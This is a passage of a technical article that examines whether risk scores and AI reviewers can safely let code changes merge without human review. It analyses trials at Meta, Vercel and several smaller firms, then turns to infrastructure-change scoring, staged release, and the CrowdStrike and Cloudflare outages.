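For that reason, a trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show that review is useless. If 23 of 5,800 reviewed changes fail and 29 of 5,800 unreviewed ones do, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing review runs from a 0.14 percentage point decrease in the failure rate to a 0.35 point increase. That range is consistent with review having no benefit, and also with its removal nearly doubling the failure rate. A team should decide in advance how large an increase it would accept, and adopt the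 gate only if the whole interval lies below that limit.

The groups can be unequal. If a team sends only 10% of low-scoring changes to review, it needs about 2,400 reviewed and 21,500 unreviewed changes to detect the same rise from 0.4% to 0.8%. That is about twice as many changes in total as an equal split requires, but fewer than half as many reviews. This design exposes users to more unreviewed changes before the result is known, so it is better suited to a gate already in use than to a new one. The team could also keep reviewing that 10% permanently, which would give it a comparison group whenever a vendor updates an agent.

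#### When nothing fails

A trial may end with no failures among the unreviewed changes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* changes is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). After 5,000 changes without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.06%, the break-even point in the earlier cost example. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need roughly 7,900 changes to support the same claim.

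The rule assumes that the changes are independent and that failures have had time to appear. Changes made by agents often aren't independent. If one prompt produces 5,000 nearly identical edits, they may all be safe for the same reason, and a small difference in the next file could make the prompt fail repeatedly.

### Stopping rules

The team should decide before the trial what would end it early. One serious failure, such as a leak of customer data, should be enough to pause the gate until someone works out whether a reviewer could plausibly have prevented the failure. If one use of RADAR causes an incident, Meta's engineers can pause that use and leave the rest running.

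For ordinary failures, the team can pause the trial when the count reaches a set limit. If it expects a failure rate of 0.4%, it should see about four failures in the first 1,000 unreviewed changes, and it might set the limit at ten. The trial would then pause less than 1% of the time if the true rate is 0.4%, about 28% of the time if it is 0.8%, and more than 99% of the time if it is 2%. The limit therefore protects users against a failure rate much higher than expected, but it can't replace the final comparison, because it would usually miss a doubling.

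Checking the main result every week and stopping when it becomes significant makes a false positive more likely. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, the chance rises to about 14%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Stopping early because the results look good is even riskier, since the most recent changes haven't had time to fail. With a 90-day window, the team has to wait 90 days after the last change enters the trial.

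### Auditing a random sample

An audit is a careful second reading of randomly chosen changes. It can find a fault before the fault causes a failure, so a team doesn't have to wait months for the result. The auditor should read the version the author first submitted, without knowing its score, whether anyone reviewed it, or what they said. Mixing in some high-scoring changes also helps, because auditors who expect to find nothing may stop looking.

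Some companies already have much of what they need to test a gate. Adams and colleagues report that under RADAR, Meta merges some human-written changes before a person reviews them. If Meta had people reread a random sample of those changes blind, it would learn how many faults the gate lets through.

Audits can also measure the catch rate if the sampled changes also went through ordinary review. Suppose auditors read 1,000 low-scoring changes and confirm a fault in 20. If the ordinary reviewers had caught 8 of those 20, their estimated catch rate is 40%.

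This works even if the auditors miss some faults. Suppose the ordinary reviewers caught 12 faulty changes, including 4 that the auditors missed. The auditors found the other 8, or two thirds of the reviewers' 12, which suggests that the 20 faulty changes they found are about two thirds of those in the sample. The sample would then contain about 30 faulty changes, and the reviewers' 12 would again be 40%. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If reviewers and auditors both tend to find the obvious faults, the estimated catch rate will be too high.

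If review catches 8 of 20 faulty changes, the 95% interval for its catch rate is wide, from 19% to 64%. Suppose a review costs $30 and a failure costs $100,000. Skipping review would then break even at a harm rate of 0.075% if the catch rate is 40%, but anywhere from 0.05% to 0.16% across that interval. This would still give a team that has been guessing a catch rate between 20% and 90% a much better basis for its threshold.

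The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch serious faults as often as minor ones. If only 0.04% of low-scoring changes would cause an incident, auditors would have to read about 50,000 changes to come across 20 that would. A team can get around this by planting realistic serious faults in its own review queue and blocking those changes from merging. This would test reviewers on familiar code under their normal workload, which the published experiments don't do. The reviewers should agree to it beforehand, without knowing when the faults will appear. In 2021, the Linux kernel's maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed changes without telling them.

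## What happened when companies let changes merge without review

A few companies have let changes merge without a human reviewer and published the results. Meta has by far the most data, and Vercel ran something close to a controlled trial, but neither company randomly chose which of its safer changes people would review. The companies that counted failures found few, but it is harder to tell whether that is because human review added little or because the gates picked changes that were unlikely to fail anyway.

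### How a change gets through RADAR

Meta's RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, is a series of checks, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person. Suppose RACER, Meta's coding agent, deletes the unused function from the earlier example. From the description that Adams and colleagues give, the change would go through these steps:

1. RADAR checks the 60-day record of the prewritten prompt that produced the change, which must include enough landed changes to judge it by.
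2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and anything that needs extra reviewers under another policy.
3. RADAR compares the change's Diff Risk Score with the prompt's threshold. Approved prompts with a strong record get P50, and other prompts get P20.
4. A language model reads the edited code. Besides bugs and security holes, it rejects performance risks, large structural changes, and anything that it expects to take a lot of effort to review.
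5. The change waits for a set delay, during which a person can still reject it, and then lands.

The deleted function would probably pass the first four steps. The delay gives the engineer who remembers the nightly billing job a last chance to object, but only if they happen to look at the change. Adams and colleagues don't say how long the delay is or how often anyone uses it.

When a person wrote the change, the default threshold is P5 and RADAR makes two decisions. The first, Verification, lets the change land immediately but requires someone to review it afterwards. The second, Approval, applies stricter criteria and can cancel that later review. The author can decline either option and wait for a reviewer. Some of the changes that RADAR landed therefore got a human review only after landing, and the published totals don't separate them from the changes that nobody reviewed.

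About 26% of changes pass Verification. A P5 threshold applied to every change would let through at most 5%, so either many organisations within Meta have loosened the threshold or the 26% is a share of only the changes that had already passed earlier checks.

Organisations can set their own thresholds. In one passage, Adams and colleagues describe an organisation whose threshold for automated changes is so loose that the score effectively filters none out, leaving the decision to the language model. Another passage gives that organisation's thresholds as P50 and P20, so it is unclear how much the score matters there. If the first description is right, some of RADAR's results are evidence about AI review combined with fixed rules rather than about risk scoring.

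PyTorch's playbook says that RADAR depends on trust in the author, and that PyTorch limits its own version to maintainers for this reason. An agent has no comparable trust, so Meta relies on the prompt's track record instead.

### Why RADAR's changes rarely fail

When Meta published its results in May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. The changes it landed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the production incident rate.

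Significance tests show that these differences are far too large to be chance, but RADAR picks changes for being low-risk, so the comparison can't show whether review would have made them even safer. In Meta's 2023 test data, where changes had gone through normal peer review, the lower-scoring half contained 35 incidents and the higher-scoring half 270, so the score alone separated two groups whose incident rates differed almost eightfold. RADAR also applies stricter thresholds to many changes, excludes sensitive code, and rejects any change the language model flags as risky. Some of the categories it accepts, such as formatting, comments and logging, would rarely cause an incident even without review.

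The gap in reverts is much smaller than the gap in incidents, perhaps because Meta trained the score to predict incidents. Adams and colleagues point out that engineers also revert changes as a precaution. Without review, a colleague can object only after the change has landed, sometimes by reverting it. If that happens often, part of RADAR's revert rate consists of disagreements that review would have settled earlier.

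The denominator is also a problem, because Adams and colleagues give both rates as a share of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't land. Some of those probably went to a person and landed later, but others may never have landed, so they couldn't have been reverted or caused an incident. If every failure came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR landed, which is the worst case, their revert rate would be a little over half the rate for other changes, and their incident rate would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes. The incident rate would still be low, but the revert rate would be much less impressive. It's also unclear whether the totals include edits by approved codemods, which skip both the score and the AI review.

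#### Whether reviewers would have caught the incidents

The paper's closest evidence on whether human review would have prevented incidents is in a footnote. Experts examined every incident that RADAR's changes caused and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. The footnote's wording is garbled, but this is the most natural reading.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of incidents, which Adams and colleagues don't give. If other changes caused incidents at the 0.17% rate that one organisation recorded in 2023, the 535,290 changes, at one fiftieth of that rate, would have caused about 18. Even if review could have caught none of those 18, the true share of incidents it could catch could still be as high as about 15%, or 45% if there were only 5 incidents.

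Even if review caught 15% of harmful changes, it would pay for itself only if more than 0.2% of changes were harmful, assuming the earlier example's costs of $30 per review and $100,000 per failure. RADAR's changes seem to be far safer than that. But a serious incident at Meta could cost much more than $100,000, which would lower the break-even rate in proportion.

The experts' judgement is also hard to check. People who know what went wrong tend to think it was easy to foresee, which probably made the experts more likely to call an incident catchable. They were also judging their own company's system, which may have had the opposite effect. The footnote doesn't describe their criteria or mention any attempt to hide which changes had skipped review. A stronger test would mix these incidents with ones from reviewed changes and give the original code to reviewers who don't know that it failed.

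#### Moving the threshold from P25 to P50

At some point Meta raised the share of changes that could pass the risk score from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes, but they don't give the earlier rate, so the size of the increase is unknown.

They also conclude that the move did not make RADAR less safe. The published figures can't support this, because they combine all 535,290 changes from before and after the move. If three quarters of those changes came before it, RADAR's incident rate could then have doubled, from 1/62 of the rate for other changes to 1/31, and the combined figure would still be 1/50.

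To test the move, Meta would need to compare changes that scored between P25 and P50 with those below P25. It presumably has the data, since it stores each change's score and investigates its incidents. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta may also have altered its models and added sources of changes during that period, which would complicate a before-and-after comparison.

#### How much time RADAR saves

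Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a cut of about 70%. It could also mean that the old time was 330% longer than the new one, a cut of about 77%.

Either would be a large saving, but the comparison is again with changes that people reviewed, which are harder on average. A comment edit would probably merge sooner than a new payment feature even if the same person reviewed both. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was only 35% lower for RADAR's changes. Adams and colleagues describe the analysis as similar to difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time, but they don't publish the full model.

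Adams and colleagues also cite a network analysis as showing that the benefit of faster review has so far outweighed the loss of knowledge-sharing. They give no figures from the analysis, and they expect the balance could shift as RADAR covers more changes.

### Vercel's trial

Vercel's test was much smaller than Meta's but had a better comparison group. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards and receives more than 400 pull requests a week. A change took 29 hours on average to merge once it was ready for review. Reviewers approved over half of the changes without a comment and approved 18% in under five minutes. The team concluded that most of these reviews weren't catching anything.

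Vercel used Google's Gemini, a language model, to read each change with its title and description and label it HIGH or LOW risk. A person must review every HIGH risk change. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure should be labeled HIGH. Styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are still switched off should be labeled LOW. Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always HIGH, and changes to certain protected paths always need human review.

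Vercel's model has to quote lines from the change as evidence before choosing a label, and it chooses LOW if it finds no evidence of risk. RADAR's language model instead treats each edit as safe only if it finds a positive reason to. Vercel's approach is riskier for a change like the deleted function, where the evidence of danger is in a different file.

The team adjusted the model to miss fewer risky changes, even if that meant more false alarms. It labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes HIGH, but only 0.2% of styling changes. It therefore labels about one in 13 of the most sensitive changes LOW. The protected paths probably catch some of those, but Phamous and colleagues don't say how many.

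#### Three phases and a loose stopping rule

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the model labelled changes without affecting what happened to them, and the team spent about three weeks improving its instructions. In the second, the model posted each label and its reasons on the pull request, and engineers could report mistakes. In the third, the system automatically approved LOW changes and added a warning to HIGH changes, which still needed a person's approval.

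The team decided in advance to stop the trial if engineers turned against the system, if deployment rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the revert rate exceeded 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%. Setting limits beforehand was good practice, but the revert limit was too high to protect against much. The usual 1.7% covers all changes, and reviewed LOW changes turned out to have a revert rate of only 0.39%. If the limit applied to unreviewed LOW changes, their revert rate could have reached 13 times that of reviewed ones before the trial stopped.

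#### 0 of 671 against 2 of 513

During the trial, 671 LOW changes merged without review and engineers reverted none of them. People reviewed another 513 LOW changes, and engineers reverted two:

| | Reverted | Not reverted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW, merged without review | 0 | 671 | 671 |
| LOW, reviewed | 2 | 511 | 513 |
| Total | 2 | 1,182 | 1,184 |

The unreviewed changes did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. If two reverts fell at random among the 1,184 changes, both would be in the reviewed group with probability (513/1,184) × (512/1,183), or about 19%. That is also the *p*-value from Fisher's exact test, well above the usual 5% threshold.

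Phamous and colleagues found that skipping review made no measurable difference to safety, but a trial with two reverts could detect only a very large difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of skipping review runs from a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the revert rate to a rise of about 0.25 points, which would take the rate from 0.39% to about 0.64%.

The trial gives better evidence about the unreviewed changes on their own. None of the 671 changes was reverted, so the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the revert rate is about 0.6%, below the 1% Vercel had set as its safety threshold. A team that would accept a revert rate of 0.6% on low-risk website changes could reasonably find this somewhat reassuring. But a count of reverts leaves out faults that people fix with a new edit, and Phamous and colleagues don't say how long they tracked each change after it merged.

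The two groups may also have differed before anyone reviewed them. Engineers could still ask for a review of a LOW change, and did so for 43% of them. They probably asked more often when they were unsure of their work, which would have put more of the dangerous changes in the reviewed group and made review look less useful than it was. Some teams like reviewing each other's code, and if those teams are also more careful, the bias would go the other way. Random assignment would have removed this uncertainty, although Vercel would still have needed several thousand changes in each group to detect even a doubling of such a low revert rate.

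The reviews may have been light. About 70% of the voluntary reviews had no comments, so the trial partly compared skipping review with getting a quick approval. The comparison is still useful to a team whose ordinary reviews are like that.

The 58% in the title is also hard to match to these results. Phamous and colleagues describe it as a share of all the repository's pull requests, but the trial's similar figure, 57%, is the share of LOW changes that skipped review. The 58% may come from a later period or refer only to LOW changes.

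#### The risky change that a person approved

One rollback during the trial involved an incident, which came from a change to the code that redirects visitors from one address to another. The model had labelled the change HIGH, and a person had reviewed, approved and merged it.

Phamous and colleagues use this case to show that the model detected a danger the reviewer missed. That is fair, but it's one case, and the model labels whole categories of changes HIGH, so the rating may have come from the category rather than from anything wrong with this particular edit. The case also counts against relying on a score to direct reviewers' attention, because the reviewer had a warning and approved the change anyway. A gate that blocked every HIGH change would have stopped this one, but it would also have stopped all the harmless ones.

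#### Whether people reviewed the risky changes better

Supporters of gates argue that reviewers who skip the easy changes will do better work on the hard ones. Vercel's results provide some support for this. The average reviewer's workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. The wait for a first review of a large HIGH change fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0, and the share of reviews of HIGH changes that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%.

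The extra security comments may have come from the warnings rather than the lighter workload. Telling reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference in the planted-fault experiment described earlier. Phamous and colleagues take the 27.2% figure from "stage 2" of the trial, which appears to be the phase when labels were visible but people still had to review everything. If so, reviewers raised more concerns before their workload fell, and a team could get the same benefit without letting any change merge unread.

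Reviewers had fewer than half as many changes to read, but they still rubber-stamped 11.9% of HIGH-risk changes, compared with 12.4% before.

The busiest time for merging at Vercel also moved from 2–4 p.m. to 6–10 p.m., and engineers merged more changes at weekends. The company presents this as freedom from waiting for reviewers, and it may be, but fewer colleagues are likely to be around at those hours when a bad change goes live. Still, rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week during the trial, and none came from an automatically approved change.

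### Meta's randomised trial of extra reviewers

Meta's trial on its riskiest changes had the strongest design of any of these tests, but it used the risk score to add human scrutiny, so it can't show what happens when a company removes review. Paraspatki and colleagues randomly assigned 7,813 changes to get an extra reviewer and a warning, and 7,981 to get ordinary review. The trial left out configuration changes.

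An author could clear the warning by getting approval from the extra reviewer or another highly recommended one, or by adding a way to switch the new code off quickly.

The 9.56% rise in the share of changes that ended below the high-risk line is a relative increase. Paraspatki and colleagues don't publish the starting share, but if it were 20% under ordinary review, it would rise to about 22%. Reviewers spent 0.97% more time actively looking at each change.

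That is surprisingly little, given that each change got another reviewer. Many of the extra reviewers may have barely looked at the code, or the other reviewers may have left the work to them. People did write 9% more long comments, so at least some of the extra review was substantive.

Authors also abandoned 13% more changes. Paraspatki and colleagues see this as a sign of greater caution, because reviewers did not formally reject more changes. This is a benefit if the abandoned changes were harmful, but the warning may also have discouraged people from merging good changes. The trial didn't measure which of these happened.

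The main weakness, which Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge, is that a lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer faults. Code authors also had a reason to aim for the score itself, because changes that scored below the threshold didn't need the extra reviewer.

A second trial, on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%, gives some reason to doubt that the risk score falls whenever a knowledgeable reviewer improves a change. Every change still got the warning and an extra reviewer, but half of the reviewers were chosen by a model designed to find people who knew the code well. Those reviewers commented 9.94% more, and total active review time rose by 10.79%, yet the trial detected no difference in how many changes ended below the risk threshold. Although it was only a third the size of the first trial, it should have had some chance of detecting such an effect.

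Meta could have learned more by counting incidents in both groups. In the 2023 data, the 5% of changes that the best model rated riskiest had an incident rate of about 0.9%. At that rate, the 7,981 changes with ordinary review would have caused about 70 incidents. That would have given the first trial an 80% chance of detecting a drop in incidents of a little over 40%. The actual rate may have been lower, and a smaller benefit would probably have gone undetected. Paraspatki and colleagues plan to connect their results to longer-term outcomes.

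### Reports from smaller companies

Smaller companies' reports mostly describe faster merging, but the companies were writing about their own systems and have reasons to present them well. Ona sells the kind of tool it tested, and Intercom sells an AI agent for customer service. Customer.io, a messaging software company, ends its post by inviting engineers to apply for jobs.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves over 19% of the company's pull requests with no human reviewer. A pilot of just over 100 changes had no reverts, which is consistent with a true revert rate of up to about 3%. In the first four weeks of wider use, 497 changes reached production without human review, but Intercom doesn't give a separate failure rate for them.

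Intercom's engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to the backend (the code that runs on servers), compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. Intercom treats this as support for automated approval, but agents write over 93% of its changes and automation approves only 19% of all changes. If those shares applied when Intercom measured the reverts, about four in five AI-written changes didn't get automatic approval. The few changes that people still write may also be unusually difficult, which would raise their revert rate whoever wrote them.

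At Ona, an AI agent can review and approve low-risk changes, but a person always merges them, according to *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026). To qualify, a change must have fewer than 1,000 edited lines and must not touch databases, infrastructure, access controls, monitoring, or the definitions of messages that services exchange. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes.

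Stark gives no figures for reverts, incidents or other failures. The team merged 4,149 changes in the four weeks after the switch, up from 1,316, so at a constant failure rate it would have had about three times as many failures. Some of the increase may come from splitting work into smaller changes, which Stark says the policy encouraged. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, so automatic approval may not account for all of the speedup.

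Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that AI approved more than 500 changes at Customer.io over three months with no production incidents. Their median time to merge was 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours before. But 500 low-risk changes are too few to show much about the incident rate. Even at the 0.17% rate that Meta recorded across all kinds of changes, 500 changes would have a 43% chance of causing no incidents.

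Bates also describes a case where the AI may have done better than many reviewers would. A developer wrote a background job that sent details of inactive users to an external service. The code passed its tests, but the object it sent also contained names and email addresses, which the service would have stored. The AI traced where the data went and sent the change to a human reviewer. In the planted-fault experiment, human reviewers rarely noticed a similar leak without a hint. An AI check that reliably found such leaks would therefore be valuable, but one success doesn't show how reliable this one is.

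*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) covers two weeks at Rewind, a company that backs up other companies' data. Its AI reviewer ran in shadow mode in the first week and could approve changes in the second, though approval didn't merge them. It approved about 40% of changes, and when a person also reviewed an approved change, they agreed with the AI about 99% of the time. North calls the numbers directional and says many of the approved changes were one-line updates to internal libraries whose tests had already passed elsewhere. Rewind has linked no reverts or incidents to the approvals, but two weeks is too short for many faults to appear.

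The tests differ mainly in what they compare, and this limits what each can show:

| Test | Design | Comparison group | Outcome | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, RADAR | Results from live use; 535,290 changes reviewed | All other changes, which are riskier | One third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate | The gate selects changes that rarely fail |
| Meta, move from P25 to P50 | Before and after, with no "before" figures published | None | 60.31% of eligible changes approved after the move | How many changes pass now, but not the added risk |
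| Vercel | Rollout in three phases | LOW changes that engineers chose to have reviewed | 0 of 671 reverted, against 2 of 513 | The revert rate without review is probably below 0.6%, but not whether review lowers it |
| Meta, extra reviewers | Randomised trial; 15,794 changes | High-risk changes with ordinary review | 9.56% more ended below the high-risk line | The warning and extra reviewer change behaviour, but not whether they prevent incidents |
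| Intercom | Pilot of just over 100 changes, then wider use | None for unreviewed changes | No reverts in the pilot | The pilot's revert rate was probably below 3% |
| Ona | Four weeks before and after | The same team earlier | Median wait for approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes | Approval became faster, but not whether failures increased |
| Customer.io | Three months of live use; over 500 changes | None for incidents | No incidents | The incident rate is probably below 0.6% |
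| Rewind | One week in shadow mode, one week live | Human reviewers of the same changes | About 99% agreement; no linked failures | People rarely disagreed with the AI, but not how many faults both missed |

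## Scoring changes to infrastructure and configuration

Meta's randomised trial excluded configuration changes, and Vercel's gate sends infrastructure changes to a person, so neither result applies to these changes. But they often arrive in the same pull requests as ordinary code, so a team that turns on a gate has to decide how to treat them.

Infrastructure means the servers, networks, databases and permissions that a program depends on. Engineers used to set these up by typing commands or clicking through a cloud provider's website. With infrastructure as code, they write text files that describe what should exist, such as three servers and a database that only those servers can reach. A tool such as Terraform compares the files with what exists, then creates, changes or deletes things until the two match.

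Configuration is a looser term for the settings that a running program reads, such as a size limit or a list of blocked addresses. Editing either kind of file can affect production even if the program itself doesn't change.

### A one-line edit that deletes a database

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a database on Amazon's cloud, and its Terraform file contains the line `storage_encrypted = false`. A security audit recommends encryption, so an agent changes "false" to "true". The reviewer sees a one-word change with a good reason behind it.

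Before Terraform acts, it can produce an execution plan, which lists what it would do. Abridged, the plan for this edit looks like this:

```
# aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
  ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Amazon's service can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform would delete it and create an empty, encrypted one. The deletion protection setting would block the deletion, and a final backup would preserve the orders, but an engineer may have turned both off while building the system and never turned them back on.

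Most of the features in a conventional risk score would make this edit look safe, because it changes one line in one file. With the invented weights from the earlier scoring example and the same author, its risk would be 0.08%, the same as for the deleted function. If someone had marked the database as part of a critical service, the risk would rise only to 0.2%.

The text can also make a safe change look dangerous. An engineer might reorganise 2,000 lines of Terraform into modules, which are reusable groups of files, without altering any deployed infrastructure. Moving an item into a module changes its address, the name by which Terraform tracks it. If the files record each change of address, the plan will show nothing to add, change or destroy. If the engineer forgets to record one, Terraform will plan to destroy the item at the old address and add a new one at the new address.

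### What a score should take into account

The execution plan is a better starting point than the edited text, but it lists actions, not their consequences. The score must also account for what depends on each affected item, who would gain or lose access, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how much of the system it could affect. The table compares the encryption edit with another one-line edit to the same file, this one to the label the finance team uses to track the database's costs.

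| | Turn on encryption | Change the cost label |
|---|---|---|
| Execution plan | Delete and recreate the database | Update it in place |
| Dependencies | Every service that reads or writes orders | Cost reports that use the label |
| Permissions | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless an access rule refers to the label |
| Reversibility | Only from a backup, possibly without recent orders | Change the label back |
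| Blast radius | The whole shop | One line in a report |

Changes to permissions need separate treatment because they can be dangerous without causing a visible failure. If an edit lets anyone on the internet read an online shop's database, the shop will keep working normally while strangers copy its data.

Whether a change can be undone depends on what it does to data, not on how easily someone can revert the file. Changing "true" back to "false" would make Terraform delete the new database and create another empty one.

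Blast radius depends on speed as well as reach. Engineers have time to notice a problem and stop a rollout that takes two days to reach every server, but not one that takes ten seconds. Two identical edits can therefore have very different blast radiuses if they are deployed through different systems.

Some of these facts, such as whether a change deletes a database, work better as eligibility rules than as parts of a score, because one such loss could cost more than thousands of reviews.

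The plan can also go out of date. If another engineer alters the database after the gate has scored a change, Terraform may do something different from what the gate approved. Terraform can save a plan and later apply exactly that plan, but it won't if another run has updated its records since the plan was saved. A gate should therefore approve a saved plan rather than only the files.

### Policy checks and learned models

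A policy check is a fixed rule that a program applies to a plan. Terraform can export the plan as structured data, so a rule can block any change that deletes a database, opens a port to the whole internet or grants administrator rights. Such a rule would stop the encryption edit every time without any training data, and the engineer could see why. It would also block the routine deletion of test databases unless someone wrote an exception, and it covers only the dangers someone anticipated.

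Learned models could in principle find less obvious dangers. Early ones adapted ordinary defect prediction to infrastructure files. *Source Code Properties of Defective Infrastructure as Code Scripts* (2018) examined 2,439 scripts from four datasets and identified ten properties that correlated with defects, including script length and the number of hard-coded strings. The scripts were written for Puppet, a tool that installs and configures software on servers. Models using these properties had a precision of 0.70 to 0.78 and a recall of 0.54 to 0.67, so they missed between a third and nearly half of the defective scripts.

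*The 'as Code' Activities* (2020) looked instead at how people had worked on the scripts, testing seven measures of development activity on 2,138 scripts from 94 open-source repositories. It then used those measures to build prediction models. Both studies aimed to help engineers decide which scripts to inspect and test, which is a reasonable use for models this accurate. Neither approach assesses what an edit would do to a running system, and the encryption edit could be in a short, tidy script that had never had a defect.

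*SENTRY* (2026) describes a machine learning system that scores technology changes at financial institutions, including configuration edits, infrastructure upgrades and security patches. It replaces a questionnaire in which the person requesting a change rates its risk. According to the paper, such questionnaires reward people who know which answers produce a low rating, and the people answering may not know about downstream dependencies, recent incidents or similar changes that failed.

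The paper also points out that many major incidents came from changes rated low-risk. This is a reason to be cautious about any gate that relies on such ratings, but it doesn't prove that the ratings were bad. Suppose an institution makes 10,000 changes and rates 9,500 of them low-risk. If 0.2% of those cause an incident and 3% of the other 500 do, the low-risk group will produce 19 incidents and the high-risk group 15. The rating separates the groups well, since high-risk changes are fifteen times as likely to cause an incident, yet most incidents still come from low-risk changes. If those incidents are expensive enough, even a good rating can't justify skipping review.

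Language models could help by tracing undocumented dependencies, but the published tests so far mostly concern source code. For instance, Kurup and colleagues' model at Prime Video uses a language model to extract facts about code, and those facts wouldn't reveal that Terraform was about to replace a database.

### Staged release as an alternative to review

Policy checks and risk scores are meant to stop a bad change before it takes effect. Staged release handles the bad changes that get through. Each change goes to a small group of machines first, which is called a canary release, and then to more groups. Software can monitor each group and roll the change back automatically if a problem appears. Nobody has to predict the fault, whether a person or an agent caused it.

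Microsoft built a well-documented system of this kind for Azure, its cloud business. Microsoft describes four layers of protection: tests before release, a safe deployment policy, local watchdogs, and a global watchdog called Gandalf. A global watchdog is useful because a small change to one service can break another that depends on it, while the changed service still looks healthy. Gandalf monitors releases across the system, detects anomalies and assesses whether a release caused them.

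Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report that their system, Gandalf, had a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 99.8% on updates to the control plane, the software that manages the cloud's own resources. About one alarm in 20 was false, and Gandalf missed about one bad release in 500. It did far better than the Puppet models, but its problem was easier because it could observe failures after they had started. A system like this can detect a fault only after it has affected some machines or customers.

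Several kinds of fault can defeat staged release:

- There may be nothing to divide into stages. The shop has only one database of orders, so Terraform can't delete 1% of it first.
- The harm may be irreversible. A rollback doesn't recover leaked data.
- The fault may appear after the last stage, as with the deleted function if a job calls it once a quarter.
- The first group may be too small. If a fault affects 1% of machines and the first group contains 100, there is a 37% chance that none of them will show it.

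Releasing a change in stages also takes time, which is a serious drawback when the change defends against an attack in progress. This is one reason security companies have sent some configuration updates to every machine at once.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it distributed a configuration update that made computers crash and restart repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, and reports disruption at hospitals and airlines.

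The update contained patterns for recognising attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the format for these patterns had 21 fields, but the program on each computer supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates had accepted anything in the last field, so the program had never needed the missing value. One of the new patterns required it, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

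A score based on past results would probably have rated the update as safe, because the format had passed a stress test in March and four earlier sets of patterns had worked. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the testing and the earlier successes among the reasons for deploying the update. Four successes are weak evidence, since even if each release had a 50% chance of failing, four in a row would succeed about 6% of the time. None of these four used the faulty field, which is why they were safe.

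A reviewer would have struggled too, because nothing was wrong with the pattern on its own. Only someone who compared it with the program's code would have noticed the missing value. CrowdStrike had an automatic validator, but it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. Comparing the number of fields with the number of values would have exposed the mismatch, and CrowdStrike put a check that does this into production eight days after the crash.

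Releasing the update in stages would have limited the damage, whatever the cause. CrowdStrike already released its program in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It did neither for pattern updates, which it classed as configuration. If 1% of the affected computers had received the update first, and their crashes had halted the release, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

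CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of its Windows installations to be back online. A score that measured reversibility by the time needed to withdraw an update would have underestimated the recovery time by more than a week.

### Cloudflare, November 2025 to February 2026

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025, its engineers changed some database permissions so that users could see details of tables they could already access. This small change caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 (Cloudflare, 2025).

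Every few minutes, a program queried the database for a list of columns and used the result to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detection model. The query didn't specify which part of the database to search, so after the permission change it returned duplicate entries. The file grew from about 60 items to more than 200, the most that the software reading it could accept. That software failed on machines across the network.

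An execution plan for the permission change would have listed some new read access, which sounds harmless. To recognise the danger, a scoring system or a reviewer would have had to trace the effect from the permissions to the query, then to the file, and then to every machine. An engineer who knew the database well could easily have been unaware of the query. A language model that searched the whole codebase might have found it, but the failure also depended on a size limit in a separate program.

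Cloudflare was applying the database change gradually, but the file went out to the whole network every time the program rebuilt it, so the effects were not gradual. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. The program produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database answered the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic about three hours after the first customer errors. A size check on the file, or a staged release of it, would have been much more useful than a closer look at the permissions.

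#### A harmless-looking change on the fast route

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare had another outage that shows why a risk score should depend on how a change is delivered. Cloudflare (2025) describes two related changes. The first increased the amount of each web request that Cloudflare's security software could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and engineers released it gradually. They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off.

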